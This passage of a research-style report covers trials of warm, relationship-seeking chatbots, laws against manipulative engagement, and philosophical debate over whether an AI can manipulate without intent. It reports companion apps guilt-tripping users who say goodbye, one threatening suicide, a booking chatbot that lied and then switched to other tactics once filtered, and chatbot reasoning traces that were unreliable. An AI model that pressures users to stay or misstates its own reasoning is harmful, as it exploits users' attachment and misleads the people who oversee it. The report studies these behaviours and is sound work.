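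Intention to seek AI companionship is closer to a preference, and the analysis adjusts for people's initial answers. A single session produced no significant difference a month later (1.3 points), so the effect seems to depend on repeated use. But the 5.8-point difference is between warm and cold chatbots, and some of it may come from cold chatbots putting people off.

Kirk and colleagues also used a behavioural test of attachment. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% of participants did it. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two studies. On average, warm and cold versions of the chatbot did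 not differ significantly on this test.

The researchers looked for individuals at risk by fitting a trend to each person's liking and sadness. They classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because their liking fell while their sadness rose. Warm chatbots produced about one more case for every 23 people than cold ones did. Warm chatbots that discussed emotional topics produced about one more for every 11 people than cold chatbots that discussed politics. This classification uses only the direction of each trend, so it includes people whose liking barely fell. People who start out enjoying a warm chatbot also have more room for their liking to fall.

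### Dose and exposure

Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked when relationship-seeking was set to λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a chatbot displays too much emotion or claims to have lived a life. When they scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median model from 2025 matched a λ of about 0.28. If the curve holds for other models, a typical chatbot of that year would have created more attachment by becoming somewhat more relationship-seeking.

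Over time, enjoyment of warm chatbots faded but sadness at parting from them grew. People assigned to emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who discussed politics, about three times the effect of warmth. That difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. The chatbots' memory of earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it.

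These time trends matter for training because a developer who compared warm and cold chatbots by ratings of a first conversation would see an 11-point advantage in engagingness, most of which would disappear within a month. Kirk and colleagues argue that companies often make this error because they collect users' preferences from single interactions.

### Choosing a chatbot or a person

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and whether they discussed personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic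 use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but this may be because people who were already struggling used it more.

A later analysis of the same trial found a change in preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined whom participants would choose to talk to about personal issues. People answered separately about AI and humans, so they could choose both:

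| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

This is the most direct measurement of a preference shift in the chatbot trials, and the open-ended group shows that the shift can happen without instructions to discuss anything personal. However, the groups differed at the start by more than chance would usually produce, possibly in part because the researchers had excluded many people for missed tasks or low use. After adjusting for initial preferences, they still found a significantly larger move towards AI in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal one.

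Participants also tended to move towards AI if the chatbot had often validated their feelings or expressed affection. This is only a correlation. The researchers did not assign those behaviours, and people who were opening up to the chatbot would have prompted more of them.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people shared an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this difference came from the human conversations. According to the paper's counts, the share who wanted an AI rose from about 68% to 70.1% in the AI group, but fell from 62% to 45.5% in the human group.

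Some of these changes may reflect new beliefs about chatbots rather than new desires, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of flattering chatbots. After five minutes with an AI, people rated it as more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected. The drop in the share of people who would choose a human is harder to explain this way, unless the chatbot also changed what they expected from other people.

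### What people do when a trial ends

Voluntary use is stronger evidence of wanting than what people say they will do in the future. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-year university students to two weeks of daily messages with a supportive chatbot, daily messages with another student, or a one-sentence daily journal. According to UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students paired with a person were the most likely to keep going after the study, followed by chatbot users and then journal writers.

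Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for 21 days. A follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming, as De Freitas notes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This doesn't suggest that ordinary people quickly become hooked on a chatbot researchers assign them, but people who seek out a companion may respond differently.

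Another test is to take AI away from people who already use it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the US, some for 14 days and the rest for one day. Two weeks after regaining access, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 SD less time on AI than the one-day group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded the most attached users.

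### Relief from loneliness, and more of it

A chatbot that people want more could still be good for them if it met a need. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, while YouTube, video games and social media did little. PsyPost describes a study in which students who used Replika were less lonely than a comparison group after one, three and five months.

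The largest trial suggests the opposite. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the study had 12,365 participants and that those who talked to AI rated the conversations as enjoyable.

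| Trial | Length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No significant difference on a measure that included social connection |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Voice or text, and different topics | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Companion or word games | No overall difference |
| Li and colleagues | 2 weeks | Chatbot, student or journal | Only texting a student reduced it |
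| Fréget and colleagues | 4 weeks | Daily personal AI conversations or life as usual | Higher with AI |
| Zhao and colleagues | 2 weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | Lower without AI (0.10 SD) |

Some of the conflict comes from timing. A conversation can relieve loneliness for an hour without reducing it over a month. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones did right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month, and the warm chatbots did not improve emotional or social health.

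The comparison group also matters. The trials that found no difference gave everyone a chatbot or another daily task. The two that found harm compared more AI use with less, so their results could reflect AI use replacing time with other people. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, participants without AI met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so this effect does not require a relationship-style chatbot. Participants in both trials that found harm also knew which group they were in, which may have affected the feelings they reported.

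Observational studies cannot establish whether relationship-style chatbots make people want them more, because loneliness may lead people to chatbots. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. More use of social chatbots predicted later emotional isolation, as measured by a single question. Feeling disconnected, as measured more broadly, predicted later chatbot use.

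### The three criteria on warm chatbots

These trials are better evidence of a preference shift under the effect criterion than the farewell experiments. A month with a warm chatbot left people more interested in AI companionship than a month with a cold one, and a month of personal conversations made more of them willing to confide in AI. The evidence that this shift was bad for them is weaker. Warm chatbots did not reduce well-being compared with cold ones, and Fréget and colleagues' trial, which found harm, did not vary the chatbot's style. No trial has shown that the people who came to want chatbots more were the ones who became lonelier.

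The incentive criterion depends on a training objective, but Kirk and colleagues set the chatbot's warmth themselves. Their trial shows that a chatbot's style can shift what people want, but it doesn't show that engagement training would produce that style. Such training might produce it, since moderately warm versions got the highest ratings for engagement. Training on those ratings would favour warmth because people enjoy it, and the stronger attachment would be a side effect. Engagement training would reward the shift itself only if people who wanted more companionship used the chatbot more. The trial could not test this because everyone followed the same schedule of conversations.

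The steering vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and its training examples included questions about the model's own goals. A steered chatbot may therefore say that it wants a closer relationship, but this is no better evidence of a represented aim than the therapy chatbot's reasoning traces were. On the behaviour-based reading, the chatbot would have intent only if it changed its approach when that approach stopped working. Kirk and colleagues chose the vector partly because it prevents such changes. In simulated conversations, strongly steered versions hardly changed their style when users asked them to.

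## Laws that ban manipulative influence with or without intent

Kirk and colleagues could measure the effects of warm chatbots on people without knowing whether the chatbots had any aim. Hardly any study of these systems has produced the evidence a regulator would need to prove an aim. Legislators in the European Union and several US states have mostly avoided this problem by writing rules that don't depend on intent alone. A rule can depend on purpose (what someone meant to achieve), effect (what the influence did to a person), technique (what the system did) or foreseeability (what the company should have expected). Many rules combine several of these.

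| Rule | What a regulator has to show | Whom it protects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique, a distorting purpose or effect, and likely significant harm | Everyone | Applies since February 2025 |
| EU KIDS Act | Simulated relationships that are likely to create emotional dependency | Minors | Proposed in September 2026 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | An interface that is likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise distort economic behaviour | Consumers | Proposed in November 2026 |
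| Washington, HB 2225 | A failure to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques | Minors | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| New York, S9051B | One of twelve listed features | Minors | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Connecticut's chatbot law | That the company could foresee the chatbot was capable of listed interactions | Minors | Takes effect in 2027 |

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

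Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans a short list of practices. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. Article 5(1)(a) covers certain techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks the ban into elements, which amount to five conditions:

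- Someone places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The objective or the effect is to materially distort behaviour.
- The distortion appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to that person or someone else.

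The conditions are cumulative, so a regulator has to establish all of them, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains.

Because of the words "or the effect", the ban can apply even if nobody sought the distortion. But "purposefully" suggests that someone must use the technique intentionally. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 favour the broader reading. According to DLA Piper's summary, they require only that the system deploy the technique, not that a human intend to deceive. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. On this reading, it should not matter whether an engineer wrote the technique into a chatbot or training for engagement produced it. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could give "purposefully" more weight.

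Suppose a company puts a companion app on the market, and the app answers a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", a reply that De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit. A regulator could call the reply manipulative because it relies on guilt, though it is not subliminal, since the user reads every word. The reply also has an effect, but the regulator would have to argue that the 26 seconds it added in the farewell experiment are a material distortion.

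Impaired decision-making is harder to establish. Most participants who wrote back after one of the tactics repeated that they wanted to leave, so they seem to have understood their choice. Significant harm is even harder to establish. Even the more effective "one more thing" reply, which kept people for an extra 82 seconds, would take up only about eight hours of a daily user's time each year, assuming it worked every time. A regulator would probably need evidence of something worse, such as lost sleep, distress or dependence. The companion that threatened suicide during a breakup would be a stronger case, because such a threat could keep someone in a relationship they want to end.

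The ban is also hard to apply to preference shifts because it concerns decisions. Someone who has come to want an AI companion over several months may open the app every evening knowing what they are choosing. They might never have made that choice without the app, but it is not obvious when the app impaired their ability to decide. A regulator would have to find the impairment in the earlier conversations that changed what the person wanted, and each of those may have had little effect.

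Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, whether distorting behaviour is the objective or only the effect. The ban covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. The chatbot's notes in Williams and colleagues' simulation described the susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent, and those traits alone would not bring them under the ban's protection.

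### European proposals on dependency and addictive design

The Commission has since proposed two laws that could require less proof of harm. The first is the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that providers of AI companions accessible to minors would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots. Because the wording covers likely effects, a regulator could act before a child became dependent.

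Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that such testing is possible but slow, since they detected a change in adults' interest in AI companionship after four weeks of use but not after a single session. A company that tested only single sessions could therefore honestly report that it had found no such change.

The second proposal, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), followed on 11 November. It would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, and add rules on digital design. Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Digital Services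 Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, already has a similarly worded ban, but it covers only online platforms. A companion app that only generates its own replies probably falls outside that ban but would fall within Article 10.

The proposal's change to the definition of a "transactional decision" could matter as much as its ban. EU consumer law protects people from practices that lead them to make a transactional decision they would not otherwise have made. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is such a decision. A pleading farewell that keeps someone in the app could therefore count as a distortion of economic behaviour even if they spend no money. Article 10, as quoted, also does not require significant harm. The AI Act does,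 so its ban probably would not cover the same farewell. The proposal's definition of vulnerability is also wider because it includes credulity.

The proposal also deals with addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that it and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. The main remedy for adults is an off switch. Shortly before the proposal was published, the Chinese news agency 财联社 (2026) summarised press reports of a draft that would let adults disable features that induce compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, notifications unrelated to the user's own activity, and rewards for daily streaks. The draft also covered AI features that simulate a relationship to encourage people to keep talking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, reports that the published proposal also includes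 an off switch for addictive features.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much responsibility with users. Evidence on preference shifts supports this objection. Someone whose wants have changed has no reason to use an off switch, though it helps people who want to stop and find it hard. Switching off may also come too late, as on X, where people who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

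Neither proposal is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states still have to consider the Digital Fairness Act, and its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. The German government had argued in October for amending the existing directive instead, according to 财联社. Meanwhile, the Commission has used the Digital Services Act against addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that a short-video platform had broken that law through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender. Of these European measures, this finding comes closest to treating the recommender itself as the problem.

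### State laws on companion chatbots

American states have gone further than the EU in listing what chatbots may not do. By September 2026, twelve states had laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Most of these laws impose extra duties when the user is a minor.

The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques", which it describes as ones that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. One of its eight examples is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when the user tries to end a conversation, cut back or delete their account. The example does not mention purpose, so a chatbot's plea for the user to stay would fit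 it whether the plea resulted from an instruction, engagement training or a novel in the training data.

Three other examples do contain a purpose word. They cover praise "designed to" foster attachment or prolong use, outputs designed to promote isolation or exclusive reliance on the chatbot, and statements designed to discourage breaks. The last is the closest match for a chatbot that answers a goodbye by promising "one more thing", because that promise simulates no distress. A company could reply that training produced the statement and nobody designed it. The Washington examples therefore cover the pleading reply most clearly and leave more room for dispute over the "one more thing" reply, which drew the most extra messages in the experiment. The list is not exhaustive, so the state could still argue that the promise is a manipulative engagement technique.

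The duty also requires only reasonable measures. A company that tests its chatbot's farewells and filters out pleading could comply even if an occasional pleading reply gets through. If it never checked, it would have a weaker defence, and it could not rely on a lack of intent to manipulate.

New York's law depends more heavily on outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports, and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, identifies the signed bill as S9051B. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) defines twelve unsafe features, most of them by what the chatbot generates. They include:

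- outputs suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions;
- outputs implying a personal relationship with the user;
- personal opinions or emotional appeals;
- "flattery or sycophancy";
- unprompted questions about the user's emotions;
- use of health or other personal information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

None of these items requires intent or harm to the child. New York could apply the flattery item to a model like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o without finding out how the thumbs-up signal had affected training. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A company must use an approved method to establish that a user is not a minor before offering them the listed features.

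One item does cover outputs that "optimize user engagement" in a way that supersedes the chatbot's safety guardrails. This comes close to the incentive criterion but leaves a large gap, because the item would not cover guilt-inducing farewells if the company had never set a guardrail against them.

Connecticut's law relies on foreseeability. Tobey and colleagues explain that a company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. The state would not have to show that a harmful interaction took place, and a company could not defend itself by showing that it took reasonable measures that failed. The law's reach depends on how "capable" is interpreted, because a persistent user can get a language model to write almost anything. A sensible interpretation would focus on what the chatbot does in ordinary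 use, which a small test can check. If a chatbot pleads with users to stay in 1% of farewells, a test of 300 farewells has a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

Colorado's law also takes effect in 2027. It requires commercially reasonable methods of estimating users' ages, and the state's attorney general released proposed rules on 11 August 2026 that may shape enforcement. In September, California added a requirement that chatbot developers assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, Levy reports. A separate California law bars social media platforms from offering addictive features to users under 16.

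### Objections to rules without an intent requirement

Critics of effect-based rules call them vague. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. It adds that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission cited no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction.

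The objection is right about the threshold. Kirk and colleagues, for example, would have counted fewer people with signs of dependency if they had used a stricter cut-off. But it is less convincing against the remedy. A switch for autoplay takes nothing away from a contented viewer, so lawmakers can accept some uncertainty about which features are harmful. A rule can also protect people who want to stop without requiring a clinical diagnosis. Researchers in the farewell experiment identified such people from what they wrote.

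Technique-based rules are clearer, but they can forbid harmless behaviour. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover tutoring tools, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final version exempts some research, technical and customer-service tools, but only if they cannot respond on other topics. It still covers a general assistant that helps a 15-year-old with algebra. The assistant may break the law if it asks whether the student is nervous about the exam, or remembers the following week that they were.

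Kirk and colleagues' trial gives mixed support to New York's choices. Its results on warmth suggest that children might lose little if chatbots became more formal. But the chatbot's memory had little effect, and emotional topics had more effect than warmth. New York restricts chatbots' unprompted questions about emotions but still lets children raise the subject themselves. The trial's participants were adults, and children may respond differently.

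Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, another ITIF publication, recommends transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. A ban on pleading with a child who is trying to leave would fit that approach better than a ban on all personal opinions. But if the law bans only a narrow list of tactics, a chatbot still trained for engagement may find a substitute, as Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot did after filtering stopped it from lying. Similarly, a company that filtered out guilt-tripping could end up with a chatbot that uses more cliffhangers.

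The Digital Fairness Act has two provisions to stop companies from replacing a banned design with another. Article 10 combines a general ban with a blacklist of designs that are always unfair, which the Commission could extend without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues also describe an anti-circumvention rule against conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance. However, the general ban brings back some of the vagueness that the blacklist removes.

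Effects are also hard to prove, because a regulator has to know what people would have done without the technique. Under the AI Act, it must also connect the effect to likely harm. Companies can measure effects much more easily because they can run A/B tests, although these usually measure engagement, not harm. Under a technique-based rule, a regulator can often rely on transcripts, which makes enforcement cheaper but also means a company can be liable for a sentence that affected nobody.

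### Adults whose tastes change slowly

An intent rule would not cover the pleading farewells in the audit unless investigators found evidence, such as an instruction, that a company wanted them. The state laws would cover many of those replies for minors. For adults, the AI Act would usually require more harm than one delayed goodbye causes, and the Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal. General consumer law may fill part of the gap. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. But deception describes slow influence poorly, because a chatbot can make someone more attached to it without saying anything false.

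Recommenders are harder to regulate than chatbots because they write no text that a list of forbidden outputs could cover. X's algorithm changed some adults' political opinions and the accounts they followed, even though every post it ranked could have been lawful. Under the AI Act, a regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique and significant harm, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on well-being. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would apply only if the interface were likely to manipulate people or distort their economic behaviour, and a change in political views does not clearly count as either.

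The recommender in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation would be even harder to catch. It became more accurate as its users' interests narrowed, but it used no false statements, guilt or pressure. If a real feed did the same over several years, users would click willingly on what they had come to like. To show that the feed had changed them, a regulator would need a comparison group that had never used it. To show harm, the regulator would also have to decide which of the users' tastes should count.

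## Whether influence without an aim can be manipulation

Legislators can ban a technique without deciding whether it counts as manipulation. Most philosophical definitions of manipulation include an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups these definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One of the newest it quotes, by Massimo Renzo (2025), still requires the manipulator to interfere intentionally with people's efforts to respond to their reasons.

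To compare the accounts on a single case, suppose that in the earlier feed, A is comedy and B is angry political clips, which can convert users who prefer comedy into users who prefer angry clips. With the same numbers as before, converting users increases total reward over 30 steps, so long-horizon training produces a policy that shows angry clips. Suppose also that this policy contains no representation of taste or conversion, and that users know software picks their clips but don't know the clips are changing what they like.

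### Five accounts and one feed

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. The manipulator acts "intentionally and covertly", as Carroll and colleagues quote them, and exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, notes that on this account the manipulator must also intend to hide the influence. People accept that they don't notice some causes of their behaviour, but they don't expect others to meddle with their decisions on purpose. The feed's influence is hidden, and it may exploit a weakness if repeated exposure changes a user's taste without giving them a reason. But users miss the influence because the change is gradual, not because anyone hid it on purpose, so on this account the feed does not manipulate them.

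Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip. The guilt trip can be obvious to her and still work. If manipulation had to be hidden, the father would stop manipulating his daughter as soon as she saw what he was doing, even if he carried on as before.

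A recent experiment suggests that awareness reduces such influence but may not end it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people take advice from a language model with a harmful hidden objective. Some also saw notices that identified the model's tactics and incentives, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards its objective. Klenk (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* that such transparency can itself be manipulative. If Klenk is right, a company could not show that its feed isn't manipulative just by telling users that the feed changes their tastes.

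Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares belief, desire and emotion to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from what the influencer sees as its ideal setting. In an example that resembles the feed, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly gave him a desire without any reason for it by paying attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway.

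Noggle does not object to all conditioning. He counts it as therapy when a psychologist uses it to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement. The feed may condition its users as the students conditioned Skinner, but the students knew that Skinner had no reason to stand in the hallway. The feed has no view of what its users have reason to watch, so it cannot try to lead them away from it.

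Noggle's later theory, defended in the book *Manipulation* and discussed in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026), treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing mistakes. Under this theory, whether a feed manipulates someone would depend partly on the user. A user who has come to enjoy angry clips is not mistaken about enjoying them, but one who thinks the clips are a waste of an evening and now watches them anyway may be making a mistake that the feed induced.

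Baron's *Manipulativeness* examines manipulativeness as a character trait rather than judging single acts. Manipulative people steer others too much, in the wrong way or towards the wrong ends, while people with the opposite vice try to influence others too little. Graff explains that the manipulative person's fault is failing to treat others as capable of making their own decisions. According to Carroll and colleagues, Baron holds that someone can manipulate without being aware of any intent to do so, as long as they intend some end and are reckless about how they reach it.

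Recklessness comes closer to describing the feed, which is trained towards a target with no limit on how to reach it. But recklessness usually means ignoring a risk one could have considered, and the trained policy cannot consider risks. Its stable tendency to steer users resembles a trait, but it has no attitude towards them.

Klenk replaces hiddenness with carelessness. On this account, someone acts manipulatively if they aim for a person to do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for it. Suppose a meditation app sends reminders because reminders raise engagement. If the designers would have sent them even if they gave users no reason to meditate, the reminders are manipulative. (The article reverses the answers when it states this test, but its definition settles which way the test runs.)

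The feed fits the second half of the definition, because it is trained without regard to whether a clip gives anyone a reason to want more like it. The first half requires an aim, and Klenk does not settle whether software can have one. If pursuing clicks counts as an aim, the definition covers the feed. But it also covers a myopic feed that shows comedy to people who already like comedy, so whether a feed counts as manipulative does not depend on whether it changes people's tastes.

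Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson drop the requirement of intention altogether. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* introduces their view, and their paper *Manipulative Machines* develops it. Graff quotes their condition that a behaviour that influences someone is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence on them or on others like them. The feed meets this condition. It shows angry clips to comedy fans because, in training, doing so gave similar users a taste for angry clips and earned more clicks. A myopic feed that changed tastes as a side effect would not meet the condition, because immediate clicks would fully explain its choices.

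### Accidents, experiments and a good tutor

The argument that manipulation requires intent starts from cases in which an influence bypasses someone's judgement, yet nobody seems to have manipulated them. In an example from Graff, Alice has been scrolling through friends' party photos and feels increasingly dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Her friend Brandon, who knows nothing of this, invites her to a concert, and she agrees without thinking clearly. Brandon has benefited from her mood, but he has not manipulated her. In a similar case from Cardiff University, someone triggers Daniel's sudden desire to get drunk and relive a past relationship.

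A learning system can also influence users by accident. One of the feed's random trials early in training might change a comedy fan's tastes, and Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation that included a single such trial would be too broad.

Intent also helps separate steering from unavoidable influence. A feed has to show something, and anything it shows may change users' tastes a little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the distinction with a crowded subway train, where passengers inevitably bump into one another. A passenger who uses the crowding to push a rival for a job off the train can't excuse the push by saying that some bumping was bound to happen.

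The intention-free view can explain these cases without referring to anyone's mind. Alice's vulnerability was not why Brandon sent his message, since he would have sent it anyway. A clip chosen at random is not shown for its power to convert viewers, but after training, the recommender shows angry clips for that reason. The accidents therefore show that manipulation requires a link between how an influence works and why it occurs, which either human intention or training can provide.

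Defenders of an intent requirement can reply that this link is too easy to establish. Suppose a bakery varies its biscuit recipe at random each month and keeps whichever version sells best. After some years the biscuits are very hard to resist, and they are full of sugar because sugar makes people want more. Few people would say the biscuits manipulate anyone. Pepp and colleagues could answer that their condition is necessary but not sufficient. They would then need a further condition that covers the feed and excludes the biscuits. One candidate is that the influence must adapt to each person, as it did with the polarizing recommender in the political news simulation. However, the simple policy of showing everyone angry clips would not meet that condition.

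Defining manipulation as requiring an intention to change people would not exempt the maths tutor, although the example is also meant to show why intent matters. If anything, a tutor built to improve learning aims to change people more clearly than a feed built to collect clicks does. The tutor is excused because it moves pupils towards true beliefs and because they can ask for its help.

Noggle can draw this distinction because his definition depends on which way the influencer means to move the person. A definition that leaves out intention can depend instead on which way the person actually moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one by Anne Barnhill, in which manipulation is influence that makes someone fall short of ideals in ways typically not in their interest. The tutor would not count as manipulative under that definition, but someone must decide what the ideals are.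 That is easy for maths, where answers are right or wrong, and much harder for a taste in political clips.

On Klenk's account, the tutor would be manipulative if it chose whatever exercises raised test scores, whether or not they helped pupils see why an answer was right. Klenk treats manipulation as a morally neutral term, so this does not mean that the tutor does anything wrong, and showing that the feed is manipulative in Klenk's sense would not show that it is objectionable.

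### Users who are affected alike

Suppose two feeds show the same clips to the same people in the same order. One uses a detailed model of human tastes to plan how to change what its users want, while the other looks up expected clicks in a table. Users end up with the same tastes either way. If manipulation matters because of what it does to people, it is hard to see why it should depend on a difference between the programs that no user could detect.

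Whether the difference matters depends on why manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two kinds of grounds. On welfarist grounds, which concern how well people's lives go, manipulation is wrong because it replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders who probably know less about their lives. That objection applies to both feeds. On Kantian grounds, which concern respect for persons, manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. Both feeds might reduce their users' agency, but a table of expected clicks probably cannot insult their dignity.

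Defenders of intent can also point to lying. A stranger who tells a traveller the wrong time for a train is lying only if the stranger doesn't believe it, though the traveller misses the train either way. Noggle treats manipulation similarly, so whether an influence is manipulative depends on what the influencer was trying to do, even if the attempt fails. On this view, two feeds can do equal harm when only one of them is manipulative.

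The comparison can also support the other side, because we would say that both strangers misled the traveller. Klenk similarly separates acting manipulatively from being manipulated, and says that an account of one is not an account of the other. Users of the table-driven feed might therefore be manipulated even though nothing acted manipulatively towards them. Noggle treats acting manipulatively as the basic notion, which gives little support to the idea that someone can be manipulated without a manipulator. But if Klenk's distinction holds, both sides are partly right, because one is describing the user and the other is describing the source of the influence.

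A more practical objection is that nobody can reliably measure intent in learned systems. Carroll and colleagues found no agreement on how to measure it, or on how much of it would be enough to call a behaviour manipulative. It is hard to measure even in people. If Smith makes Jones angry, Noggle explains, an observer who wants to know whether Smith was manipulating Jones must find out three things:

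- how angry Smith thinks Jones should be
- how angry Smith thinks Jones already is
- what effect Smith expects to have

Noggle concludes that society should encourage people to examine their intentions and feel guilty about manipulating others, rather than rely on blame or punishment. A feed can do neither, so this remedy doesn't work for it. A chatbot can describe its intentions, but the therapy chatbot's reasoning traces showed that such descriptions can be unreliable.

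Defenders of a definition that requires intent can answer that intent may matter even if it is hard to prove, as it does in criminal law. This is a good defence of the definition, but it does not make the definition usable for auditing software.

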